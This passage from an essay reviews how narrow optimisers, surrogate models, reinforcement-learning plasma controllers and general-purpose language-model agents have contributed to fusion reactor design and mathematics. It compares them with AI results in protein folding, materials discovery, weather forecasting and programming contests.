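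The same researchers also built a new diffusion model. When they gave it the detailed properties of stellarators already known to hold their fast ions well, its designs met the limit 43.6 percent of the time without pressure and 60.9 percent with it. When they took the properties of random stellarators and changed only the requested loss to 10 percent, the success rate fell to 6.7 percent, lower than picking test designs at random. The network can produce a good stellarator from a consistent description of one, but it can't do so reliably from a request for low losses alone.

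Its successful designs also tended to resemble known ones. They typically differed from the nearest training shape by 7 percent of the plasma's radius, while the surrogate-driven optimiser's designs often differed by more than 20 percent. An engineer who wants a new kind of design may have to accept more failures.

One remedy is to collect data where the surrogate is likely to be wrong. Tracing ions in every candidate to find the surrogate's worst errors would have taken too much computing time, so Padidar and colleagues looked for shapes whose aspect ratio a similar network predicted badly. A computer can check the aspect ratio almost instantly. Designs with an aspect-ratio error of at least 1 percent were over 40 percent more likely than average to have a large error in the predicted losses. They added about 21,000 designs to the dataset this way. People devised the method, but a program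 could then apply it without understanding why it works.

### Errors that the slow code shares

Rechecking a design with the slow code removes only part of the uncertainty. The full error in a surrogate's prediction is

real − surrogate = (real − slow code) + (slow code − surrogate)

An engineer can calculate the surrogate's error relative to the slow code by running the slow code. Finding the slow code's own error requires a real machine, or at least a code that contains whatever the slow one lacks. The surrogate was trained on the slow code's output, so it inherits all of that error, and the two programs can agree perfectly while both are wrong.

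The fast-ion simulations leave out collisions between particles, and they use an idealised magnetic field instead of one produced by real coils. They also don't calculate turbulence, which can let heat leak out of a plasma even when it holds its fast ions very well. Two designs with the same fast-ion losses could therefore differ greatly as reactors, and tracing more ions would not show which is better.

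Physicists know about these gaps and have other codes for many of them. They can run those codes on the best designs or add the results to the score. Effects that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with, as are materials whose behaviour no code predicts well. Someone has to notice that an experiment disagrees with the simulation and work out why, and the case for general intelligence is strongest for open-ended problems like this.

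### Coils that bend under load

Coil design is a good example of adding a known effect to the search. Strong magnetic fields exert enormous forces on the coils that produce them, so a coil with an ideal shape on the computer can bend by centimetres when the current is switched on, which changes the field. Engineers usually check for this after choosing the shape, using a finite-element calculation that divides the coil into thousands of small pieces and works out how each pushes on its neighbours.

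Kaptanoglu and Gil (2026), in *A proof-of-concept for automated AI-driven stellarator coil optimization*, check the stress on coils during the search. Their program deforms a stored mesh of each coil as its shape changes, recalculates the forces and stresses, and penalises designs whose average stress is too high. In a test on a well-known quasisymmetric plasma shape, the penalty reduced the worst displacement from about 16 centimetres, which no working machine could tolerate, to about 1 centimetre. It also cut the peak stress to roughly a tenth, but made the field less accurate.

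To save time, the search uses a coarse mesh, which gives stresses within about a factor of two of those from a finer mesh. The program therefore recalculates the final design on a finer mesh, as one would recheck the output of a surrogate. The model also assumes that each coil rests on springs under its lowest 15 percent. A real support structure would be more complicated and could change the stresses and the best shape.

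Kaptanoglu and Gil also automated the choice of which searches to run. They used a genetic algorithm, which makes small random changes to the settings of successful runs and tries some entirely new settings. The program creates the starting coils, adjusts the weights of the penalties, runs the physics checks and adds the result to a public ranking. Without supervision, it produced 443 sets of coils. One had only three distinct coils, which leaves plenty of room to reach the plasma. Scaled up to the size of a reactor, it compares with an earlier three-coil design as follows:

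| | Automated search | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of the distinct coils | 157.5 m | 182.0 m |
| Sharpest bend (curvature) | 0.28 per m | 0.53 per m |
| Smallest gap between coils and plasma | 2.95 m | 2.74 m |
| Average field error | 0.19 percent | 0.09 percent |
| Peak force, per metre and turn of cable | 0.32 MN | 0.22 MN |

The new coils are 13 percent shorter, bend about half as sharply and leave more room for a blanket, but they double the field error. Kaptanoglu and Gil describe the forces as comparable, but the new design's peak force is 45 percent higher. The new design is better only if short, gently curved coils matter more than low forces and an accurate field. The stress check is off by default and was demonstrated in a separate run.

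Accuracy matters because some plasma shapes are very sensitive to small errors. With another set of coils for the same plasma, moving them by an average of 1.38 millimetres doubled the field error. That test used a machine with a radius of only 1 metre, so a larger one could tolerate larger movements. Still, a cheap reactor needs coils that a factory can make without extraordinary precision, and a score based on the perfect shape alone would not measure this.

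The genetic algorithm found competitive coils without any built-in knowledge of fusion, which is good evidence that component design can run without general intelligence once people have set it up. The setup was considerable, though. Researchers chose the plasma, the limits on length and spacing, the physics codes and the rules for ranking results, and general-purpose language models wrote most of the software. A language model can also replace the genetic algorithm in choosing the runs, but the published coils don't depend on this.

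Kaptanoglu and Gil hope that automation will extend to designing the plasma, the blanket and other parts. Their results so far are mostly for one plasma shape, and they have yet to compare the program systematically with human designers. Automating blanket design would also require a search that accounts for neutrons, heat, corrosion and repair, and there is no reliable code for scoring designs on some of these.

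### Learning to hold a plasma

Narrow systems have gone further in plasma control than in reactor design, and have run real machines. A tokamak's plasma can drift into the wall within milliseconds, so a computer has to keep adjusting the currents in the surrounding coils. Engineers traditionally build separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and spend a lot of effort making them work together.

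In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, replaced most of the conventional plasma control system on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne with a single neural network. They trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The reward depended on how closely the plasma matched a target shape and current. The network then controlled the real machine, setting the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It held several plasma shapes, including an experimental arrangement with two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

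The simulator was imperfect, so the researchers varied its physical parameters during training to keep the network from depending on exact values. They also discouraged the network from entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. This was a sensible way to stop the network from exploiting the simulator's errors, but it relied on people knowing where the simulator was weak.

Control also has the advantage that errors can be corrected quickly. If the plasma moves a little further than the simulator predicted, the sensors register this almost at once and the network can correct it at its next step, so a small error in the model often does little harm. By contrast, a designer who misjudges the heat leaking from a plasma may find out only after the machine is built, when correcting the mistake could mean replacing the magnets.

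### Avoiding instabilities on DIII-D

A plasma held in the right place can still become unstable. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect to form separate loops, called islands, which let heat escape. The islands can grow until the plasma disrupts. High pressure makes this more likely, but it also produces more fusion power, so operators want to run close to the stability limit without crossing it.

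In 2024, Jaemin Seo and colleagues reported a controller for this problem, which they had tested on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. They first trained a network on records of earlier experiments to predict the likelihood of a tearing instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A second network then learned to adjust the heating beams and the plasma's shape. Its reward rose with the plasma's pressure as long as the predicted risk stayed below a chosen threshold. In the experiments, the controller lowered the pressure when the risk increased and raised it when the risk was low enough.

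The method did not require a complete theory of tearing instabilities, because the network was trained on data from past experiments. This makes it attractive for existing machines but less useful for the first power plant of a new type, which has no record of earlier instabilities. Operators could start with data from smaller machines and retrain the network as they went, but they would want to avoid learning from disruptions in the plant itself, because a single bad one could damage it.

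*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes a framework called PACMAN that makes it easier to run such controllers. It connects the whole chain, from processing the sensor readings to sending commands to the machine, so researchers don't have to rebuild it for every network. They have used it in at least five kinds of experiment:

- A reinforcement-learning controller aimed for plasmas that sustain their current without a transformer, which a tokamak needs in order to run continuously.
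- A predictor looked for edge-localised modes, which are bursts of heat and particles from the plasma's edge.
- A controller acted on Alfvén eigenmodes, waves that fast ions can excite and that can throw those ions out.
- Another controller used a model of the plasma to plan changes in how quantities such as temperature vary from the centre to the edge.
- A system for tearing instabilities combined predictions with fixed rules for switching between responses.

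The paper calls PACMAN a "general algorithm", but it is general only in that many different controllers can use it. Each controller still does its own job, and people built the connections between them. This is close to Drexler's idea of specialists sharing common software. The experiments show that one framework can support many narrow controllers. They are weaker evidence that all of them could control one plasma together, since an action that reduces one instability may worsen another.

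### How control can make a plant cheaper

Better control can change which reactor designs are possible. Fusion power density grows with beta² × B⁴, so a plant that a controller can run safely at a beta 10 percent higher produces 21 percent more fusion power from the same magnets and volume. Alternatively, the designer can keep the power constant and reduce B² by a factor of 1.1. This lowers the forces on the coils, which also depend on B², by about 9 percent, so the coils need less steel.

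The designer could count on that saving only if the controller were extremely reliable. Operators of a research tokamak can often try again after a failed shot lasting a few seconds, but a plant has to run for months, and one missed warning could cost more than the steel saved. The designer would probably keep some of the old margin until the controller had run for a long time on a similar machine.

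Plasma control also constrains the reactor's design. A network can't respond to a change that no sensor detects, and it can't correct one without a coil, heating beam or other device that acts fast enough. Research machines such as DIII-D have many instruments close to the plasma. In a power plant, neutrons would damage many of these, and every opening for an instrument takes space from the blanket. The designer therefore has to decide which sensors to keep, and the controller has to work with those.

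A plasma controller can't choose a reactor's design, because it learns to operate a machine that already exists, either in a simulator or in a laboratory. It can show that a particular set of coils and sensors can control a particular plasma. An optimiser could train a new controller for each proposed machine, use the result as part of the machine's score, and reject machines whose plasma the controller can't hold steady. Someone would still have to propose the machines, and might choose a stellarator, which needs much less of this control.

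## What general-purpose models have done in fusion research

People set up a narrow optimiser's search, monitor it and decide what to try when it stalls. Since 2025, several research groups have given part of that work to general-purpose language models, while conventional codes still calculate the physics. Researchers have also used such models to settle an old question in plasma mathematics without relying mainly on a simulator.

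### A design assistant for fuel capsules

*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes how MADA, Livermore's capsule design assistant, divides its work among several language-model agents. One plans, and another edits the input files for MARBL, Livermore's simulation code. A third submits runs to a supercomputer, and a fourth analyses the results and proposes new designs. Each agent can use only a fixed list of tools, because the researchers found this more reliable than letting the agents write and run arbitrary code. The version in the paper uses general-purpose reasoning models with no extra training in physics.

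A MARBL run takes about five minutes, so MADA trains a surrogate on about 3,000 runs to predict a whole implosion in microseconds. In the main demonstration, a design consisted of five numbers: the radius of the gas at the capsule's centre and the thicknesses of the fuel ice and three shell layers. People chose the ranges for these numbers and the test for ignition, a curve of fuel temperature against compression. The language model proposed 20 designs, examined plots of the surrogate's predictions and proposed 20 more. By the ninth round, all 20 designs were above the ignition curve.

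This ignition was only simulated. Shachar and colleagues say that using the method for real shots would first require calibration against experiments and estimates of the simulations' errors. They also concede that a traditional optimiser would have succeeded on this problem. That is hard to dispute, because ten values for each of five numbers give 100,000 designs, and a surrogate that takes two microseconds per design could evaluate them all in a fifth of a second.

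The language model also made a mistake that a standard routine would have avoided. Its plan for the first batch specified Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into 20 intervals, draws one value from each, and shuffles the values separately for each of the five numbers. Yet in the first four designs on its published list, all five numbers rise together from the bottom of their ranges. Shuffling would produce this pattern with a chance of 1 in 24⁴, or about 1 in 330,000. Designs whose numbers rise together leave out combinations such as a small gas core with thick ice. Later rounds still reached ignition, so the mistake did little harm.

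MADA's main advantage is that designers can change the objective in a sentence of English, and the software then rewrites the files and reruns the search. Designers usually weigh several objectives, because the capsule with the highest predicted yield may fail if a layer is slightly too thick. MADA saves skilled labour, but it doesn't find capsules that an optimiser would have missed.

### Choosing the next stellarator run

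Stellarator designers seldom get a good plasma shape from a single optimiser run. After each run, they look at what improved and what got worse, then change the weights in the objective function or let the optimiser vary more of the Fourier terms that describe the shape. Sometimes they go back to an earlier design. In *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization*, Zhang, Meng and Xu (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, make these choices.

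In each round, the model received measurements of the current design and a summary of earlier rounds, and proposed four runs. DESC, a newer alternative to VMEC, carried out the optimisation and calculated the results. People had chosen the type of stellarator, the plasma's pressure and the numerical limits a finished design had to meet, and the model could not change those limits.

The researchers started from 23 plasma shapes in a public database. Only five met every limit at the start, and 19 did after eight rounds each. The medians suggest where most of the gain came from:

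| Measure | Limit | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from quasisymmetry | below 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Error in the balance of forces | below 10⁻⁴ | 0.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.40 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Share of the plasma passing a stability test | at least 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sharpest curve in the surface, per metre | below 33.2 | 62.56 | 33.00 |

The median starting value was already within the limit on each of the first three measures. The most common fault was sharp curves, and the median finished design is only just smooth enough. A short script that raised the penalty on whichever limit a design had broken might also have repaired many of these shapes.

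A longer run of 50 rounds gives better evidence of planning. In round 17, the model continued from a design with a larger deviation from quasisymmetry because its surface was smoother. By round 44, the deviation had fallen to about a ninth of its starting value and the design met the other limits. A greedy script, which always keeps the design with the smallest deviation, would have rejected the step in round 17. But some simple methods also accept temporary losses. Simulated annealing, for example, accepts some worse designs at random so that the search doesn't get stuck. The run also ended with a deviation about 40 times its ambitious target.

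Zhang and colleagues leave coils, fast-ion losses and turbulence for later tests. The model therefore managed one stage of component design, and the 19 acceptable shapes are candidates for further work.

### Turbulence and a misleading winner

*AI-Accelerated Gyrokinetic Predictions of Turbulent Transport for Stellarator Design Optimization* (Churchill, Landreman and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate model of turbulence, the main way heat escapes from modern stellarators. The surrogate learned from more than 200,000 runs of the turbulence code GX, covering about 23,000 magnetic configurations. It accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in runs held back from training. A GX run takes up to ten minutes, while the surrogate takes milliseconds. An optimisation that had taken 12 hours with GX took less than ten minutes with the surrogate.

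People made the most important decision before any language model was involved. They began by minimising the heat flow at a fixed temperature gradient, and the optimiser cut it by 25 to 50 percent. But when they calculated the temperature that the plasma would reach, it had hardly improved. A simple model explains why. Turbulence is weak until the temperature gradient g passes a critical value g_c, and then the heat flow Q rises steeply:

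Q = k × (g − g_c)

The heating fixes Q, so the gradient settles at

g = g_c + Q/k

Because k is large, the last term, Q/k, is small. If g_c is 2 and Q/k is 0.1, for example, halving k raises the gradient only from 2.1 to 2.2, while raising g_c by half raises it to 3.1. The first optimisation had mostly lowered k, and a faster search for the same objective would not have helped, so the researchers changed the objective to raising g_c.

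They then asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to plan a search over the optimiser's settings. Codex defined a score and wrote both the code to run the search and a genetic algorithm to choose the settings. The algorithm ran 16 optimisations per generation, kept the best four, and altered or combined their settings for the next generation. The search completed 758 optimisations over 52 generations in about 72 hours. People made small corrections and extended the running time, but the genetic algorithm chose the settings.

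The best-scoring design was useless. At two places in the plasma, the surrogate predicted very little turbulence however steep the gradient became. The surrogate averages 100 neural networks, and their predictions for those places varied widely, which suggests the shape was unlike the training data. The design also failed a DESC check that its magnetic surfaces fit inside one another properly.

Codex's score used neither the disagreement between networks nor the check on the surfaces, so the genetic algorithm kept breeding from such designs. The surrogate was very accurate on average, but the search selected one of its errors, as the selection arithmetic in the previous section predicts. Using a general-purpose model to set up the search did not prevent this. The researchers had not asked for such checks, and they found the fault only when they examined the winning design.

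Among the optimised designs that passed the checks, the median predicted gain in ion temperature at the plasma's core was about 20 percent and the largest was about 44 percent. Earlier work had found about 10 percent. The predictions assume fixed density and electron temperature and leave out some kinds of turbulence, so they may not apply to a real machine.

Churchill and colleagues also tried having the language model reason out each next step instead of using a genetic algorithm. The model got stuck making small changes and explored fewer combinations. They give no figures and say this happened with the particular prompt they used, so the result is anecdotal. Still, it shows that a strong language model won't necessarily search better than a simple algorithm.

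### Grad's conjecture

The conjecture concerns the equations that VMEC solves for the magnetic field B and the pressure p. In units where μ₀ is 1, they are

(∇ × B) × B = ∇p and ∇ · B = 0

The first equation implies that pressure is constant along every field line. The field lines should therefore lie on nested surfaces, each with its own pressure, to hold a hot core inside a cooler edge. The symmetry of an ideal tokamak makes such solutions fairly easy to find. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad conjectured that no smooth solutions of this kind exist without such symmetry. His later, more precise version was that, apart from certain symmetric exceptions, there are no families of solutions that vary smoothly with a parameter.

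His doubt came from surfaces on which every field line closes on itself. If the pressure changes smoothly across such a surface, the integral

∮ dℓ / |B|

taken once along a closed line, has to be the same for every line on that surface. Otherwise the equations give infinite currents. When the twist of the field lines varies from surface to surface, surfaces with closed lines lie arbitrarily close to one another. In a machine without symmetry, there seemed to be no reason for the integrals to match on all of them. Designers carried on anyway, with codes such as VMEC that assume nested surfaces and look for the best approximation.

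Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*, were the first to refute the conjecture. They set up the problem in July and wrote a detailed plan for the proof. GPT-5.6 Sol and two of Anthropic's Claude models then filled in technical steps and helped with the calculations. The models also wrote a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and the mathematicians checked the proofs themselves. Their paper, which appeared in September, proves that solutions exist but gives no formula for them.

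Also in September, Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, published explicit formulas for two families of solutions. Matt Landreman, a physicist at the University of Maryland who also worked on the turbulence study, states that he discovered them using GPT-6 Astra Pro, an OpenAI model. The idea behind the first family is short enough to follow here. The magnetic force can be written as

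(∇ × B) × B = (B · ∇)B − ∇(|B|²/2)

The term (B · ∇)B describes how the field changes along its own direction. If it equals −∇Q for some smooth function Q, which here has nothing to do with heat flow, then the pressure

p = constant − Q − |B|²/2

balances the force exactly. Landreman's starting point is a symmetric field, a special case of one that L. S. Solov'ev published in 1968. For this field, (B · ∇)B is simply (−x, −y, −4z).

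We can now stretch the whole field, including its arrows, by a factor a in the x direction and b in the y direction. A point at x in the new field was at x/a in the old one, where the first component was −x/a. Stretching the arrows multiplies that by a, which gives −x again. The same happens with y, and z doesn't change. The stretched field therefore still balances a smooth pressure, although it no longer has the symmetry of a tokamak. Varying a and b produces a smooth family of solutions, which Grad had said should not exist.

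In this family, every field line closes after one trip round the ring, and the integral that worried Grad equals 2π for each line. In the second family, the twist varies from surface to surface, so some lines close and others never do. The second family's formulas are more complicated, but it is closer to the situation that had seemed impossible.

Landreman confirmed all the equations by hand and published scripts that compare the formulas with numerical solutions. A later paper by other mathematicians, *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (2026), describes his families as explicit solutions with nested surfaces and constructs further counterexamples in knotted rings.

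### Extensions with Gemini, and why they are not reactors

Landreman listed several open questions, including whether similar formulas exist without stellarator symmetry. A half-turn about a horizontal axis leaves a field with this symmetry unchanged, apart from its sign. Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026), in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*, gave his paper and the questions to a small team of agents running Gemini 4. The agents produced promising formulas within hours. For one family, the solution was to add a lopsided term to Solov'ev's field before stretching it, and for the other, to let a constant in the formulas be a complex number.

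The researchers, who included Landreman, chose the problem and steered the agents. They independently rederived every result and checked it with algebra software. Gemini 4 Argon also drafted parts of the paper and wrote code for checking the formulas. Three of the four researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, so they are not neutral about its abilities. But anyone can check the formulas without relying on the researchers' account of how they found them.

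In a November follow-up, *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods*, Issan, José and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 4 agents to find formulas for rings with any number of identical sections. The earlier formulas covered rings with at most two, whereas most stellarators have three or more, and Wendelstein 7-X has five. The researchers again posed the problem, guided the agents and checked the derivations.

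These formulas are useful for testing codes such as VMEC and DESC. Users of these codes normally have no exact solution to check their results against. With a formula, they can measure the code's numerical error. Solutions without stellarator symmetry also test parts of the software that symmetric cases never use. These tests don't measure how well the equations describe a real plasma, since the equations omit turbulence, for example.

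The formulas are also far from a reactor design. The researchers looked for fields they could write down exactly, and did not optimise them for confining fast ions or for simple coils. It is still unknown whether a field of this kind can be perfectly quasisymmetric without being symmetric like a tokamak. The November paper proves that all three of its families are unstable, because neighbouring tubes of plasma can swap places and release energy. An unstable solution is unsuitable for a power plant, but it can still test whether a code solves the equilibrium equations correctly.

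### Did the work need a general model?

Landreman's result is the best evidence among these cases that a general-purpose model can contribute an idea as well as choose settings. The conjecture had stood for 59 years, and the model helped to find formulas that no optimiser was searching for. But the paper doesn't describe the prompts or the failed attempts, so it is hard to tell how much of the idea came from Landreman. Once somebody had thought of stretching known fields, a program could easily do it and test the results. A system trained only on mathematics might also have found the same formulas, so the case doesn't show that the model's broader knowledge was necessary.

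The three design studies better support the opposing view, that conventional codes do the physics and a modest coordinator would be enough. A traditional optimiser could have done MADA's capsule search. In the turbulence study, Codex wrote a genetic algorithm, which then chose the settings. Codex saved programming time, but a company could keep using the finished program without the general model. Zhang and colleagues' long run is the best counterexample, because the model kept adjusting its choices as different faults appeared.

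None of these cases tests the more ambitious claim that a general model can link different fields of engineering. MADA changed a capsule, and the other two systems changed a plasma shape. No agent had to weigh a better plasma against a thinner blanket, a more expensive magnet or a longer repair. Broad knowledge should help most with these trade-offs, but success at adjusting one component is weak evidence that a model can make them well.

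A fair comparison would give the same codes, starting designs and computing budget to three coordinators: a script with fixed rules, a small model trained on records of earlier runs, and a frontier model. Researchers would count how many of each coordinator's designs passed final checks run with detailed codes that no coordinator could alter. If the script did as well as the frontier model, choosing the next run would not require general intelligence, at least for that component.

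Comparing the language model with a script would require more than 23 designs. Suppose a script succeeded on 15 of Zhang and colleagues' designs, all of them among the 19 on which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. The two would differ on only four designs. If they were equally good, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four differences favoured the language model. With twice as many designs and the same pattern, the chance would be 1 in 256. Researchers should also repeat each run, because a language model can make different choices from the same starting point.

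Zhang and colleagues did not run this comparison. They say that measuring their agent's efficiency will require testing it against fixed, greedy and random coordinators with the same budget, and against a version of the agent without its memory. Churchill and colleagues tried both a genetic algorithm and step-by-step reasoning but report no matched test. A good experiment would also include a fault that nobody had told the coordinators about, such as a surrogate that fails on unfamiliar shapes. A script can check only for faults that its author anticipated, so a general model should have its biggest advantage on faults like this.

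## Specialised against general systems in other sciences

None of the fusion studies compared a narrow system with a general one on equal terms, but other sciences have used both kinds for longer. Specialised systems were clearly better at predicting protein structures and the weather, while general models overtook them in programming contests and mathematics. In materials science, chemists still dispute how much the specialised systems achieved.

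### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The researchers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. The network then predicted shapes for about 350,000 more sequences, and the researchers trained a fresh copy on the archive plus the most confident predictions.

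AlphaFold also uses evolutionary data. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so AlphaFold compares related proteins to work out which parts of the chain lie close together. It keeps a table of all pairs of amino acids and repeatedly revises each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to, since no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. The designers built this geometry into the network. AlphaFold's competence is narrow, but people with much broader knowledge decided how it should work.

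The test was unusually clean. In CASP, a contest held every two years, entrants predict structures that laboratories have recently solved but not published. A common measure of error is

RMSD = √((1/N) × Σ dᵢ²)

where N is the number of amino acids compared and dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of amino acid i, once the two structures have been laid over each other. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median error over the best-fitting 95 percent of each structure was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8. On the contest's combined score, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, AlphaFold got 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1.

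*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021) reports that decades of laboratory work had determined protein structures covering only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold extended this coverage to almost all human proteins by predicting their structures. The laboratory work made AlphaFold possible, as the cell biologist James Rothman stresses in *Starting at Go* (2023). Without the structures it produced, there would have been no data to train AlphaFold on and no way to score its predictions.

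AlphaFold did much less for drug development. A drug company needs to know which molecule will bind to a protein, whether the body absorbs it, whether it is toxic, and whether blocking that protein helps patients. The protein's shape helps with the first question, and AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict the position in which many small molecules bind to a protein. Answering the other questions still requires tests in cells and animals, followed by clinical trials, in which roughly nine out of ten candidates fail. If finding the structure took six months of a ten-year programme, getting it instantly would shorten the programme by 5 percent.

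### Crystals that exist on a computer

Google DeepMind tried a similar approach on inorganic crystals. Its system, GNoME, altered known crystals to generate more than a billion candidates, and a neural network estimated the energy of each. A slower physics calculation, density functional theory, checked the promising ones, and the results became new training data. The score measured stability. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has less energy, so the program calculated

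d = E(candidate) − min Σ wᵢEᵢ

where E is energy per atom and the weights wᵢ describe the mixture. A candidate with a negative d beats every known alternative.

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of GNoME's selected structures that passed the physics check rose from under 6 percent to over 80 percent over six rounds. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were more stable than the alternatives known beforehand. When these were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained as new stable crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures.

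In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. They picked ten database entries at random and matched each to a known structure type. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities, and another 23,529 contained other highly radioactive elements. Together these entries make up 11 percent of the database.

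Their most serious criticism concerned order. GNoME's crystals give every element its own positions, but in a real crystal similar elements often share positions at random. The physics calculation applies at absolute zero, where randomness has no advantage. At a temperature T, nature minimises energy minus T times entropy, and two elements that share a site equally gain

k × T × ln 2

per atom on that site, where k is Boltzmann's constant. In a furnace at 1,000 degrees Celsius, this comes to 76 millielectronvolts. If half the atoms in a crystal share sites in this way, the gain is 38 per atom, whereas GNoME's typical error in predicting the calculated energy is only 11. The network imitates the calculation very well, but the calculation leaves out something larger than the network's error. This is the problem of a surrogate that agrees with its slow code while both are wrong.

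### Making the crystals

At A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, robots mixed and heated powders and measured how the products scattered X-rays. An algorithm then checked whether each attempt had worked and adjusted the recipe if it hadn't. In 2023 its builders reported 41 new materials from 58 targets after 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements shared the same crystal sites, which the automated analysis had misidentified as the target versions, where each element has its own sites.

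The laboratory's builders partly conceded the point in January 2026. In *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), they say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and four that the X-rays could not confirm, which leaves 36 successes from 57 targets. As *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out, Cheetham and Seshadri had criticised GNoME's list of predictions, not A-Lab's experiments. A-Lab still showed that robots can run a synthesis campaign.

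In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues reported in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that they had tried to make 34 compounds that three public databases list as stable or nearly so. GNoME's own list was not among the three. Only three compounds both formed a predicted ordered structure and were new to the literature. A fourth formed a new structure that differed from the predicted one. The researchers melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, which is quick and cheap, so slower methods might work for some of the compounds that failed.

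Another narrow program could have prevented some of the wasted effort. Di Gianluca and colleagues list its estimate, for each compound, of the chance that elements would share sites. At least 14 of the 34 compounds had a chance above one half, and none of those formed the predicted ordered structure. Skipping them would have raised the success rate from 9 percent to about 15 percent. Most of the remaining failures had other causes, such as the ingredients separating into known compounds.

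Chemists who restricted the search did far better. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a project by Gautier and colleagues that looked only at compounds of three elements with 18 valence electrons per formula unit, a family that chemists understand well. The team made 15 of the 16 new compounds it attempted. Its prediction method was also specialised, but people chose which family of compounds to apply it to.

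### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is a clearer success. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GraphCast, a network trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2017. The training data amount to about 57,000 snapshots, one every six hours, each covering about a million points on the globe. GraphCast predicts the next snapshot from the latest two, then uses that prediction to make the following one. Forty steps give a ten-day forecast, in less than a minute on one specialised chip. GraphCast was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures.

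The centre has since begun running its own learned model daily alongside its conventional one. Forecasters can trust such a model because they can check its predictions against the actual weather within days, and nobody disputes what counts as success. The learned models still depend on physics. The centre made the historical reconstruction by combining observations with a conventional simulator, and GraphCast needs the same kind of processing for its starting snapshots.

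Learned forecasts are weaker on weather without precedent. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the conventional model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the leading neural networks. The same year, Qiang Sun and colleagues trained a network on data that excluded the strongest tropical cyclones, and it badly underestimated such storms when tested on them. A fusion plant would also be without precedent, since every existing tokamak has run below Q = 1.

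### Programming contests

A general model's best-documented win over a specialised system is in competitive programming, where contestants write programs that must pass hidden tests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), from OpenAI, compares two general reasoning models, o1 and o3, with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that the company adapted for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Engineers gave o1-ioi extra training on code and designed a procedure for it. It wrote 10,000 solutions to each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted the best. The ratings on the contest site Codeforces were:

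| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting solutions that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation was worth 541 points, and the next general model added another 510. In the usual rating formula, a lead of 510 points means a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−510/400)) = 0.95

of finishing ahead. On the 2024 olympiad problems, with 50 submissions each, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. Without being given a procedure, o3 had learned to write a slow but obviously correct program and check its fast one against it.

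The result mainly shows that a company can spend months tuning a system by hand and then find that its next general model does better without the tuning. It doesn't show that broad knowledge beats narrow knowledge, because the specialised system was itself a general model with additions, and o3 had received much more training, some of it on code. OpenAI also tested o3 after the contest.

But hand-designed procedures soon returned. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) got a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad from a freely available general model by generating, grouping and ranking many solutions. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) built a system specifically for the 2026 olympiad. It scored 535.4 in a run that the organisers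 did not supervise, while the best human scored 498.27.

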